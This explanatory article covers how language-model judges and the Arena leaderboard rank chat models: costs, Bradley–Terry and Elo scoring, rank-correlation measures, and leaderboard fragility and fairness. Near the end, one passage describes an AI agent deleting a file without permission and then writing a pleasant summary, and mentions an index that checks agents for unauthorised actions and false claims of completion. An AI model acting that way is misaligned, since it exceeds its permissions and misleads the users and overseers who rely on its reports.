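# Automatic evaluation of chat models against human preference: cost, running time and validity

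## What automatic evaluation of chat models does and what it replaces

In automatic evaluation of chat models, a language model judges the answers of other models in place of people. A chat model is a language model (a program that generates text) trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Developers want to check repeatedly during a project which version of a model people will prefer. Asking people is the most direct way to find out, but it is slow and expensive. Since 2023 researchers have therefore built benchmarks, including MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, that rank models within minutes for a few dollars. Developers trust these rankings because they resemble rankings from human votes. How closely the two match depends on several choices in the benchmark's design, most of which also affect its cost.

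### Answers without a key

Many tests of language models work like a multiple-choice exam. Each question has one right answer, a script compares the model's choice with the key, and the score is the share of matches. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe this kind of evaluation as straightforward to carry out and to trust. It doesn't work for a request such as "write a travel blog post about Hawaii", where thousands of different posts would all be good. Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, score an answer by how much its wording overlaps with that of a reference answer, but a good post about volcanoes shares few phrases with a good post about surfing. Metrics that compare meaning instead of wording would still need references varied enough to cover the range of good answers.

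Exam scores can also miss differences that any user would notice. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compares the base model LLaMA-13B with Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on conversations. Given a multiple-choice question about the US Federal Reserve's bond purchases, both correctly answered that the purchases increase the money supply, so an answer key would score them equally. When then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, LLaMA-13B repeated its line about the money supply three times, while Vicuna-13B explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment.

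### Votes on pairs of answers

Human preference, meaning a person's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt, needs no answer key. The largest public collection of such choices comes from Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chatbot Arena*, a visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The designers asked for comparisons because they saw no way to hold a crowd of strangers to one grading standard. Two people may give the same answer seven and nine out of ten, but each can usually tell which of two answers they like more.

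The drawback is the number of votes needed to rank a model. By January 2024 the site had gathered about 240,000 votes, an average of 8,000 per model, and was receiving 1,000 to 2,000 more a day. Collecting 8,000 votes on a single model would therefore have taken all of the site's traffic for four to eight days. Arena has grown a great deal since, but LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025 still put the votes needed for a stable ranking at about 3,000, and ruled out testing every model because of cost and time. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (updated April 2026), require at least 1,000 votes and typically more. Companies can enter unreleased models under code names, within limits. This works for a handful of candidates shortly before a launch, but not for a team that produces a new version every day and wants to know by the evening whether it is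 better than the previous day's.

Hiring people directly is faster to arrange but expensive. When Stanford researchers developed AlpacaEval, they paid crowd workers about $300 for every 1,000 comparisons, which took about 10.2 hours of working time. Their 2023 judge, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, made 1,000 comparisons in 24 minutes for $13.60. Several people working at once can finish sooner, but the cost stays the same. Human comparisons for a test of 805 prompts would cost about $240, so testing fifty versions of a model would cost about $12,000.

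A language model can replace human judges only if its choices resemble theirs. In an early study supporting the idea, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's choices matched human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other.

### One evaluation from start to finish

AlpacaEval began as a development tool for Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford. Its documentation sets targets of under five minutes and under $10 per run, and a high correlation with human judgement. For version 2.0, released in January 2024, the documentation reports runs of under three minutes for less than $10 in OpenAI fees, and a correlation of 0.98 with Arena's ranking.

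In each run, the developer's model answers a fixed list of 805 instructions. The software pairs each answer with a stored answer to the same instruction from the anchor, the model that every model on the leaderboard is compared against. It puts the two answers in random order, because judges tend to favour the first answer they read, and asks the judge to pick the better one. In version 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is both the anchor and the judge.

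AlpacaEval's documentation includes a real comparison of two answers to "How did US states get their names?", one from GPT-4, the model under evaluation, and one from a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, the anchor. Both answers grouped the names by language of origin. The judge chose GPT-4 Turbo's. The default judge outputs a single token, the smallest unit of text a model produces, but the variant used here writes a short explanation. The reasons given were the winner's bold headings, additional examples and extra categories, while GPT-4's answer was described as "accurate but less comprehensive". The explanation leaves out a factual disagreement about the origin of "Alabama", which one answer traces to Choctaw words for "thicket clearers" and the other to words for "plant gatherers" or "herb gatherers". This verdict fits the documentation's warning that automatic judges give more weight to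 style than to factual content.

The software records each verdict as a number from 1 (the judge prefers the anchor) to 2 (the judge prefers the model under evaluation). Here it recorded 1.0. Subtracting 1 gives the model's credit for the prompt, which is zero in this case. The model's win rate is its average credit over all 805 prompts. The default judge in version 2.0 also allows partial credit. The software reads the probability that the judge assigned to each verdict and uses the probability of the verdict favoring the model as its credit. For example, a model with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 on three prompts has a win rate of 57%, whereas counting wins would give 33%.

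Sorting the models by win rate produces the ranking. In the 2024 results from Dubois and colleagues, GPT-4 had a win rate of 23.6%, below Claude 3 Opus at 29.0% and above Mistral Large at 21.4%. The anchor's win rate is 50% by definition. The leaderboard now sorts by a version of the win rate that corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

AlpacaEval's developers recommend the tool for quick, repeated checks during model development. They advise against relying on it for more important decisions, such as whether to release a model, partly because its 805 instructions may not represent advanced use and because it does not measure the harm a model could do.

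### The four parts of a benchmark

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, break benchmarks of this kind into four components:

- **The prompt set** is the fixed list of requests that every model answers, such as AlpacaEval's 805 instructions.
- **The judge** is the language model that takes the place of human voters.
- **The type of judgement** is what the judge has to produce. In pairwise comparison it sees two answers and picks one; in pointwise scoring it sees a single answer and gives it a mark, for instance from 1 to 10.
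- **The aggregation method** is the rule that turns thousands of separate judgements into one score per model. AlpacaEval's basic rule is a plain average.

The division matters because benchmarks usually differ in several of these parts at once. Arena-Hard's developers reported that it agrees with people more closely than AlpacaEval does, and credited their choice of prompts. Gao and colleagues point out that Arena-Hard also has its judge give a verdict on a five-point scale, while AlpacaEval's judge makes a simple choice, so comparing the two benchmarks cannot show which difference was responsible. Isolating the cause requires an experiment that changes one part and holds the others fixed.

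The number of judgements needed also depends on their type. With 20 models and 500 prompts, pointwise scoring takes 10,000 judgements. Comparing every model with every other, in both orders to cancel out the judge's preference for a position, takes 190,000. Comparing each model only with an outside anchor, again in both orders, takes 20,000, which is why most automatic benchmarks use an anchor.

### Bradley–Terry strengths and the Elo scale

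A win rate against a common anchor needs no further statistics. Arena's votes do, since its visitors see many different pairs of models, and a model that happened to meet weak opponents would have a flattering win rate. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site handles this with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each model one number, its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

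P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

The probability is one half when the two models are equally strong, and it rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. It depends only on the difference between their strengths, so the analyst can fix one model's strength at any value. A computer then searches for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable.

Most leaderboards convert the strengths to the Elo scale used for chess ratings. The conversion given in *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each strength by 400 and divides by the natural logarithm of 10, so one unit of strength equals about 174 Elo points. Arena also adds 1,000 to bring its scores into the range of chess ratings, and calls the rescaling "a purely cosmetic transformation". A 400-point lead means the odds are ten to one that people prefer the stronger model, and a 100-point lead means they prefer it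 about 64% of the time.

Suppose model A wins 75 of 100 votes against model B, B wins 60 of 100 against model C, and nobody has compared A with C.

- A's odds against B are 3 to 1. The gap in strength is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10, or 191 Elo points.
- B's odds against C are 1.5 to 1. The gap is about 0.41, or 70 Elo points.
- With C fixed at 1,000, B stands at 1,070 and A at 1,261.
- A's lead of 261 points over C corresponds to odds of 4.5 to 1, so the model predicts that A would win about 82 of 100 votes against C.

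The method is useful on a site with hundreds of models because it can predict the result for a pair nobody has voted on. It assumes that a single number can describe each model's strength against all opponents. If A then won only 70 of 100 votes against C, no three strengths would reproduce all three results, and the fitted strengths would only approximate them.

Arena originally used the chess procedure too, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games. This makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but much less sense for a model that stays the same from one vote to the next. In December 2023 the site's operators switched to fitting all votes together, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) update reported much more stable ratings as a result.

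A judge's win rates convert to Elo points in the same way. GPT-4's win rate of 23.6% on AlpacaEval places it about 204 Elo points below GPT-4 Turbo. This gap reflects the judge's preferences, and it matches the gap in human preferences only to the extent that the judge chooses as people do. When every model is compared with the same baseline, converting win rates to Elo points does not change the models' ranking.

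### From MT-Bench to Arena-Hard v2.0

The table gives the original specifications of four widely used benchmarks, most of which Lushtaku and colleagues have compiled.

| Benchmark | Year | Prompts | Anchor | Original judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2023 | 80 two-turn questions | None for its 1–10 scores; GPT-3.5 Turbo in pairwise mode | GPT-4 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 2024 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023 preview) | GPT-4 Turbo (same version) |
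| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 2024 | 500 | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023 preview) |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 2025 | 750 | o3-mini for hard prompts; Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | GPT-4.1 by default; Gemini 2.5 on the official leaderboard |

The anchors and judges used in the 2023 and 2024 versions are now out of date. AlpacaEval's first anchor, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, was already too weak within months. GPT-4 beat it on 95.3% of prompts, which left better models almost no room to show an improvement. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard v0.1, which used harder prompts and gave the judge each pair of answers twice, once in each order. Evaluating a model this way takes 1,000 judgements and costs about $20, compared with $10 for AlpacaEval.

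The prompt sets have lasted longer than the judges. Lushtaku and colleagues' JudgeArena software runs all four benchmarks with any judge the user chooses, partly because nobody can repeat the original evaluation once a company updates or withdraws a closed model. But scores from a new judge are not comparable with the published leaderboards.

### What a saving can cost

A developer can save on a benchmark by using fewer prompts, a smaller judge, or one order of answers where Arena-Hard uses two. Any of these changes may reduce agreement with people, and the price doesn't show by how much. AlpacaEval's developers tested an extreme case, a "judge" that always picks the longer answer, which costs nothing and takes no time. On individual pairs, it agreed with the majority of human annotators 62.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single human annotator. But when it ranked whole models,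 the correlation with the human ranking was only 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the GPT-4 judge. Checking only individual pairs could therefore have made the free judge look like a good substitute for people. The comparison covered just nine models, so both correlations are rough, but the gap between them is wide.

The loss therefore has to be measured, which requires the human votes that the benchmark was supposed to save. AlpacaEval's developers used about 17,700 human comparisons covering 22 models, which comes to about $5,300 at their rate of pay. Over thousands of later runs, the cost per run is small. But the result holds only for models and prompts like those in the collection. Lushtaku and colleagues tested current judges on 20 closely matched recent models and found that no judge's ranking correlated with Arena's at 0.8 or better.

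## Choosing the human judgements to be matched

A benchmark's correlation with human preference depends on which collection of human choices developers compare it with. They can use Arena's overall ranking, its rankings for single categories of prompts, the individual votes it has released, or labels from annotators they pay. These collections come from different people and prompts, so an automatic judge may agree well with one and poorly with another.

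### Rankings, votes and paid labels

Arena's overall text ranking is the usual choice because it is free and covers hundreds of models. A developer can use it to check system-level agreement, meaning whether the benchmark ranks models in the same order as people do. It contains no answers, so a developer can't use it to check whether the judge and voters agree on a particular pair of answers. It also combines every kind of request that visitors type, and it corrects for answer style, which a benchmark may not do.

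A category ranking is a closer match for a benchmark of difficult prompts. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that the Hard category contains about a third of all prompts. The Expert category, added in November 2025, contains the 5.5% selected for depth of reasoning and specificity. Eight further rankings cover occupational fields such as medicine and law. Narrow categories have fewer votes and therefore wider margins of error. In Arena's text ranking of 18 November 2026, the second-placed model had 20,779 votes and a margin of error of ±5 points. If 5.5% of those votes came from expert prompts, only about 1,140 would count towards the Expert ranking, and the margin would be about ±20 points.

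Measuring instance-level agreement requires individual votes. In July 2025 the site released about 140,000 of them, and *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source software behind the leaderboards, can fit a ranking to them in a few lines of code. Each pair of answers normally has a single vote, from the person who wrote the prompt. A developer whose judge disagrees with that vote can't tell whether the judge made a mistake or the voter had unusual taste. Some releases may also lack the answers that a judge needs to read. According to Arena's FAQ, the available data includes prompt text, voting outcomes and model pairings, but not full conversation logs.

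Only paid annotators can give several opinions on the same pair, which lets the developer measure how much people disagree, and do so for the developer's own prompts and unreleased models. At the rate AlpacaEval's developers paid, four opinions on each of 1,000 pairs would cost about $1,200. However, paid annotators have to guess what whoever wrote the prompt wanted, while Arena visitors judge responses to their own prompts.

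### How Arena collects votes and computes ratings

Visitors to Arena can keep chatting with both anonymous models until they have a favourite, and besides "tie" they can choose "both are bad". Votes cast after the site reveals the models' names don't count. LMSYS, the research group that founded Arena, wrote in its 2024 paper on the site that it also filtered out conversations in which a model gives away its identity. At that time 77% of conversations were in English, and the average conversation had 1.3 turns. Since September 2025 Arena has removed votes from users whose voting patterns look statistically arbitrary.

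The site decides which two models a visitor sees. The 2024 paper proposed choosing pairs in proportion to how much one more vote would narrow the uncertainty about them:

P(pair) ∝ σ/√n − σ/√(n + 1),

where n is the number of votes the pair already has and σ measures how much those votes vary. A pair with 100 votes is then about 32 times as likely to come up as an equally variable pair with 1,000. Under Arena's rules of April 2026, public models usually have equal chances, with extra appearances for new and leading ones. To stop frequent pairs from dominating, the calculation gives each vote a weight that falls as the pair's chance of appearing rises. Arena computes the margins of error with a method that remains valid in large samples even when a single strength per model doesn't fully describe the votes.

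In May 2026, Arena started counting votes from some of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one model. It had begun turning 10% of these chats into battles between two random models. The new votes come from longer and harder conversations, with more coding. Arena found two new biases in them, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. It added a term for each to the Bradley–Terry model. With a left-hand advantage of c, for example, the chance that model A on the left beats model B becomes 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − c)), where a and b are the models' fitted strengths, which no longer include the benefit of position. Rankings saved before and after the change still reflect somewhat different prompts, so a developer who reports a correlation with Arena should also report the date of the ranking.

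By November 2026, Arena's text ranking covered 421 models. Arena's *$100M in eight months*, an announcement from the middle of the year, reports more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors across all its services, which now include images, video and coding. The title refers to the paid evaluations Arena sells to AI companies and other businesses. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026) puts annualised revenue from these evaluations at $100 million. Some of Arena's customers are therefore companies whose models it ranks.

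### Disagreement between people

People often disagree about which of two answers is better. They agreed about 80% of the time in the MT-Bench study and 65.7% of the time in AlpacaEval's data. Those studies used different people, prompts and models, so neither figure is a universal rate.

This disagreement limits how well any judge can do on individual pairs. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Two people chosen at random agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. The best possible judge always picks A and agrees with a random person 70% of the time, because the other 30% prefer B.

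A collection of pairs has a similar ceiling. If two people agree on 80% of pairs, a judge can match single votes at most 80% to 89% of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread. The ceiling is 80% if people are unanimous on three pairs in five and evenly split on the rest. It is 89% if about 89% of people prefer the same answer on every pair. A judge that matches single votes 80% of the time may therefore be at the ceiling or have room to improve, and only repeated labels on the same pairs can show which.

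Today's judges could still predict Arena's votes more accurately. In July 2026 the site introduced AutoEval, which replaces voters with a reward model, a program trained on millions of past votes to score each answer. Arena found that it predicted human preferences 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. That gain would have been impossible if those judges had already reached the limit that human disagreement places on accuracy.

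Rankings are much steadier than single votes because individual differences in taste tend to cancel out. For a model that wins about half its battles, the 95% margin of error on its win rate after n votes is roughly 0.98/√n. This is about 680/√n points on the Elo scale, or about 21 points with 1,000 votes and 5 with 20,000. Arena's published margins are similar, at 10 points for a model with 4,273 votes and 3 points for one with 84,375. Averaging can't remove an error that most voters share, such as preferring confident answers even when they are false.

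### How few votes can decide first place

Small margins still matter when models are close together. In the November 2026 ranking, the first model led the tenth by 29 points and the fiftieth by 55. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer the first model to the fiftieth only 58% of the time.

Since November 2025, Arena has shown a rank spread beside each model's position, giving the best and worst ranks consistent with the models' margins of error. The top two models, at 1,526 and 1,522 points, could each be anywhere from first to third. A model in 24th place with 3,995 votes had a spread from 9th to 50th. A benchmark that ranked this model 40th would differ from the listed order but could still be consistent with the votes behind it.

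Huang and colleagues tested for the same weakness in a 2025 study by removing votes. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that deleting less than 0.3% of the ratings changed the top-ranked model on most of the platforms they examined. The ranking method causes this when the leaders are close. It also happens in sport, where removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top-ranked team.

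In Arena's November figures, the leader had 4,273 votes and was 4 points ahead. Removing about 50 of its wins would have erased that lead, even though the whole list was based on millions of votes. An analyst would have to pick those votes deliberately, since deleting 50 at random would change almost nothing. The result therefore undermines claims about which model is first far more than the broad order of hundreds of models. A benchmark tested on a dozen leading models is much more exposed to this problem than one tested on a wide range.

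### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's rules

Collecting more votes reduces random error but does not correct unequal treatment of companies. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals.

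Their best-known finding is that some companies could privately test many unreleased variants, see the scores and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 in a single month before releasing Llama 4. Even if 27 variants were identical and each collected 3,000 votes, luck would put the highest score about 13 points above their true strength on average. Fresh votes after release would remove that advantage, but if the variants really differed, the company would still benefit from having found the one Arena's voters like most.

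Llama 4 also showed that the model on the leaderboard may differ from the one people can use. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Simon Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the customised model's battles and added the public version to the leaderboard. The customised model still ranks ninth in the votes released that July, so anyone using those votes as a reference should consider leaving it out.

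Singh and colleagues also found that some companies received far more data than others. They used the battles each company's models appeared in to estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while the providers of 83 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) together received 29.7%. On some days, models from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of battles, ten times the highest rate for providers such as the Allen Institute for AI. Of the 243 models, 205 had stopped appearing, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirement can distort ratings because a retired model's score comes from older prompts and opponents than those used to rate newer models.

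To test the value of Arena data, the researchers trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Arena, but it is an automatic benchmark, so the gain does not show how human voters would have responded. The evidence for images is more direct. Arena (2026) reports that training on 5 million of its votes, combined with explicit quality criteria, raised an existing image model to second place on its live leaderboard. Such a gain is overfitting if a developer's users want different things from Arena's voters.

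Arena disputes that uneven sampling biases its scores, stating in its rules that, because of the reweighting, "the Arena scores remain unbiased" however often each pair appears. But reweighting does not change the fact that companies whose models appear more often collect more conversations. LMSYS (2024) had disclosed the sharing in a policy published in March 2024, which offered companies early access to conversations with their own models. The table compares the study's five recommendations with the rules of April 2026.

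| Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's rules |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Companies receive private scores and may withdraw unreleased models; they can't stop a test of a public one |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | All companies may test several, within "our system's constraints"; the rules give no number |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire models that are inaccessible, superseded or worse than cheaper ones; there are no quotas |
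| Choose pairs to reduce uncertainty, without favouring large companies | Usually equal chances, with more appearances for new and leading models |
| Disclose every retirement | A public list records all retired models |

The rules fully meet only the last recommendation. They also deal with lucky variants in a way the study did not propose, by labelling a privately tested model "preliminary" after release until it has collected enough fresh votes. Developers choosing models for a validation study can avoid much of the problem by excluding preliminary scores and checking that each listed version is publicly available.

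### What voters miss

Even a fair vote records only what the voter noticed. Most people won't check the facts in an answer, particularly when they are asking because they don't know the subject. In July 2026 Arena added an optional ranking to measure what voters overlook. Its software extracts claims that can be checked on the web, search agents estimate the probability that each is true, and the answer with the higher average probability wins a separate "factuality battle". An answer with no checkable claims ties with a truthful answer and beats a false one.

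The first results covered about 130,000 text battles. Answers contained five checkable claims on average, and 87% of claims were true. If errors were independent, about half the answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim. Models that people preferred were only slightly more factual than others, and most of the top models lost points as factuality was given more weight. OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's models rose or held steady, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or held steady. The default setting gives factuality a weight of 25%. The factuality results depend on an automatic fact-checker, which Arena calibrated against human-verified claims but which can still make mistakes.

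Other failures don't appear in the answer. An AI agent working on someone's computer may delete a file without permission and then write a pleasant summary. Arena's Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, checks 90,000 agent sessions with 27 models for unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims of completion. Agent Arena, which opened in June, ranks agents partly on how users behave, for example whether they download the resulting files or have to repeat a request.

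These measures have problems that a simple vote avoids. Agent Arena's original score for responding to correction rewarded models for fixing a mistake when a user pointed it out, but not for avoiding mistakes. Arena changed it in September 2026. Similarly, a model can get a perfect factuality score by saying nothing informative. Voters reject such answers because they can tell whether a reply deals with what they asked. Arena therefore keeps preference in the combined ranking, and argues that good formatting and prose deserve some reward because clear communication is part of a chat model's job.

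If a developer wants to know which version of a model people will choose, the benchmark should reproduce human preferences, even where voters overlook errors. A judge that penalised every factual error might measure quality better but predict votes less accurately. Developers therefore have to choose the reference before the judge. Those who care about accuracy or safety need separate labels for them, because matching Arena votes more closely can't add information that the voters didn't have.

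## Measuring how well a benchmark matches human preference

Developers usually summarise how well a benchmark matches human preference as the correlation between its ranking of models and a human ranking of the same models. This correlation depends on the benchmark, but also on which models the developers test, how many they test and which human ranking they use. For example, length-controlled AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.98 in its developers' study. In another study, the correlation was 0.92 or 0.88, depending on which of Arena's rankings the researchers used.

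### Comparing two rankings

Spearman's rho measures how far each model moves between the two rankings. If d is the difference between a model's two positions and n is the number of models, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Kendall's tau counts pairs of models. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

When there are ties, the denominator becomes √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂)), where T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in each ranking.

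Suppose a benchmark ranks 20 models correctly except that the top three are in reverse order. Two models are each two places out, so Σd² is 8 and rho is 1 − 48/7,980, or 0.994. The 20 models form 190 pairs, of which three are in the wrong order, so tau is (187 − 3)/190, or 0.968. Both figures are close to 1, but a developer who used the benchmark to choose the best model would pick the third best. Rho and tau would both be −1 if they were calculated on the top three models alone.

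Tau is easier to interpret than rho because, without ties, the share of pairs in the wrong order is (1 − τ)/2. A tau of 0.8 means one pair in ten is in the wrong order. Rho squares the differences in position, so it penalises one large error more than many small ones. If a benchmark ranks 20 models and swaps first with second, third with fourth and so on, rho is 0.985 and tau is 0.895. If it moves the worst model to the top and leaves the others in order, rho is 0.714 and tau is 0.8.

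### Precision and confidence

Rho and tau use only the order of the scores, so they ignore the size of the gaps and whether different prompts would produce the same order. Li and colleagues therefore proposed three further measures when they introduced Arena-Hard. All three rely on bootstrapping, in which the researchers redraw the judge's results at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculate every model's score each time. The spread of the recalculated scores gives each model a 95% confidence interval.

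Separability is the share of model pairs whose intervals do not overlap:

separability = (pairs with non-overlapping intervals) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Agreement with confidence measures how well a benchmark's ranking of models matches the ranking from human votes. A pair of models scores 1 if the benchmark and the human votes both separate the two with confidence and put them in the same order, −1 if both separate them but in opposite orders, and 0 if either fails to separate them. The measure is the average score over all pairs.

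The pair-rank Brier score treats the benchmark as a forecaster:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ(p − o)²,

where N is the number of pairs, p is the bootstrap estimate of the probability that one model in the pair is worse than the other, and o is 1 if it is worse in the human ranking and 0 if it is not. Lower scores are better. A benchmark that gives the correct order a 90% chance adds 0.01 to the sum, and one that gives it 60% adds 0.16. When the favoured order is wrong, the same levels of confidence add 0.81 and 0.36. A benchmark that put every pair at 50% would score 0.25.

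The table shows the results for three benchmarks on the same 20 models, with Arena's English ranking of 13 April 2024 as the reference. The counts of wrongly ordered pairs follow from tau.

| Measure | Arena-Hard v0.1 | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.899 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.800 | 0.779 | 0.642 |
| Pairs in the wrong order, out of 190 | 19 | 21 | 34 |
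| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with confidence | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Brier score | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

MT-Bench has almost the same rho as the other two but separates only 43 of the 190 pairs. As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose the true scores of 20 models are exactly one point apart and each measured score has a margin of error of ±5.25 points. Two models' intervals are then separate only if their scores differ by more than 10.5 points, which is true of 45 pairs, or 24%. But the models span 19 points, so the errors rarely put a weak model above a strong one, and the expected correlation between measured and true scores is about 0.9. These figures are very close to MT-Bench's. However, such a benchmark would rank the better of two neighbouring models first only about 60% of the time.

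Li and colleagues define agreement as an average over all pairs. MT-Bench separates only 22.6% of pairs, so its agreement could not reach 26.6% under that definition. For the figures in the table, they presumably averaged only over pairs that the human votes separate.

A benchmark can separate models reliably but rank them differently than people do. With Claude 3 Opus as its judge, Arena-Hard still separated 83.7% of pairs, but its rho fell to 0.77. The overlap test is also stricter than an ordinary significance test. If two intervals are equally wide and the errors are independent, the gap between the models has to be about 1.4 times what a test at the 5% level would require.

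### Published correlations

Arena-Hard's advertised correlation (rho) with human preference is 98.6%. This was measured against Arena's ranking for difficult English prompts, with style control (a correction for answer length and formatting) applied to both the benchmark and the human votes. Without style control on either side, rho was 96.7%. Against the general English ranking, it was 93.2%. All three comparisons used the same 20 models, with 6, 12 and 19 pairs in the wrong order respectively.

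Votes on difficult prompts are a reasonable reference for Arena-Hard, but the 98.6% figure measures how well it predicts preferences on hard requests with the effect of style removed. The 93.2% figure is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know what users in general will choose.

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) published the largest comparison of judges from that period, *JuStRank*. They tried 48 combinations of judge and scoring method on answers from 63 models to Arena-Hard's prompts, and the best had a tau of 0.83.

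Studies from 2026 have mostly found lower agreement. Lushtaku and colleagues measured a rho of 0.67 to 0.78 for judges with tuned settings. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, ran Arena-Hard v2.0 with 22 anchors and found an average tau of 0.48. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges reassess 4,000 Arena battles that also had human votes. They had registered a prediction that the median tau would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67.

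| Study | Benchmark or judges | Models | Human reference | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 38 | Arena ranking | ρ 0.98 |
| Dubois and colleagues, 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected | 38 | Arena ranking | ρ 0.94 |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 20 | English, April 2024 | ρ 0.92, τ 0.78 |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Same 20 | Hard English prompts, style-controlled | ρ 0.88, τ 0.71 |
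| Li and colleagues, 2024 | MT-Bench | Same 20 | English, April 2024 | ρ 0.90, τ 0.64 |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | MT-Bench | Same 20 | Hard English prompts, style-controlled | ρ 0.91, τ 0.78 |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Arena-Hard v0.1 | Same 20 | English, April 2024 | ρ 0.93, τ 0.80 |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Arena-Hard v0.1 | Same 20 | Hard English prompts | ρ 0.97, τ 0.87 |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Arena-Hard v0.1, style-controlled | Same 20 | Hard English prompts, style-controlled | ρ 0.99, τ 0.94 |
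| Gera and colleagues, 2024 | Best of 48 judge set-ups on Arena-Hard prompts | 63, of which 59 are on Arena | Hard English prompts | τ 0.83 |
| Lushtaku and colleagues, 2026 | Seven judges with tuned settings | 20 with the most battles | Votes released in July 2025 | ρ 0.67 to 0.78 |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, 2026 | Arena-Hard v2.0, DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 22 | Arena text ranking | τ 0.32 to 0.58 |
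| Han and Kim, 2026 | Five judges | 9 | Votes on the same battles | τ 0.17 to 0.89 |

Rho and tau values are not directly comparable. For roughly bell-shaped data, Don-Yehiya and colleagues' average tau of 0.48 corresponds to a rho of about 0.67, which is close to the bottom of Lushtaku and colleagues' range.

### Why the figures differ

Much of the difference comes from how widely the models vary in quality. If the models' true strengths have a standard deviation of s, and the benchmark's errors have a standard deviation of e and are unrelated to strength, the expected correlation between scores and strengths is about

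r = s / √(s² + e²).

An equally accurate benchmark correlates less with human preference when the models tested are closer in strength. If a benchmark's errors have a standard deviation of 20 Elo points, the correlation is 0.98 for models whose strengths have a standard deviation of 100 points, and 0.78 if that standard deviation is 25 points. Arena's current top 50 models span 55 points. If they were evenly spread, their standard deviation would be about 16 points and the correlation would be 0.62.

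The models in the early studies varied widely in ability. Li and colleagues tested 20, including Claude 3 Opus, with a win rate of 60.4% on Arena-Hard, and Vicuna-33B, with 8.6%. Lushtaku and colleagues attribute their lower correlations to testing stronger models that were much closer in ability.

Measured agreement also depends on how many models are tested. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, compared more than 40 benchmarks using many different subsets of models. With small subsets, the standard deviation of tau across subsets approached 0.25. Tau between MT-Bench and Arena ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the number of models. A team that tests a handful of models can therefore get an excellent or a mediocre tau by chance.

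Changing the human ranking used as the reference can reverse the order of two benchmarks. Length-controlled AlpacaEval had a higher rho than MT-Bench against the general English ranking, but a lower one against the style-controlled ranking of hard prompts. The benchmark and the human ranking also have to match in whether they use style control. When Li and colleagues applied it only to the human votes, Arena-Hard put 14 pairs of models in the wrong order. When they applied it to the benchmark as well, the number fell to 6. A benchmark without style control is at the same disadvantage against Arena's overall ranking.

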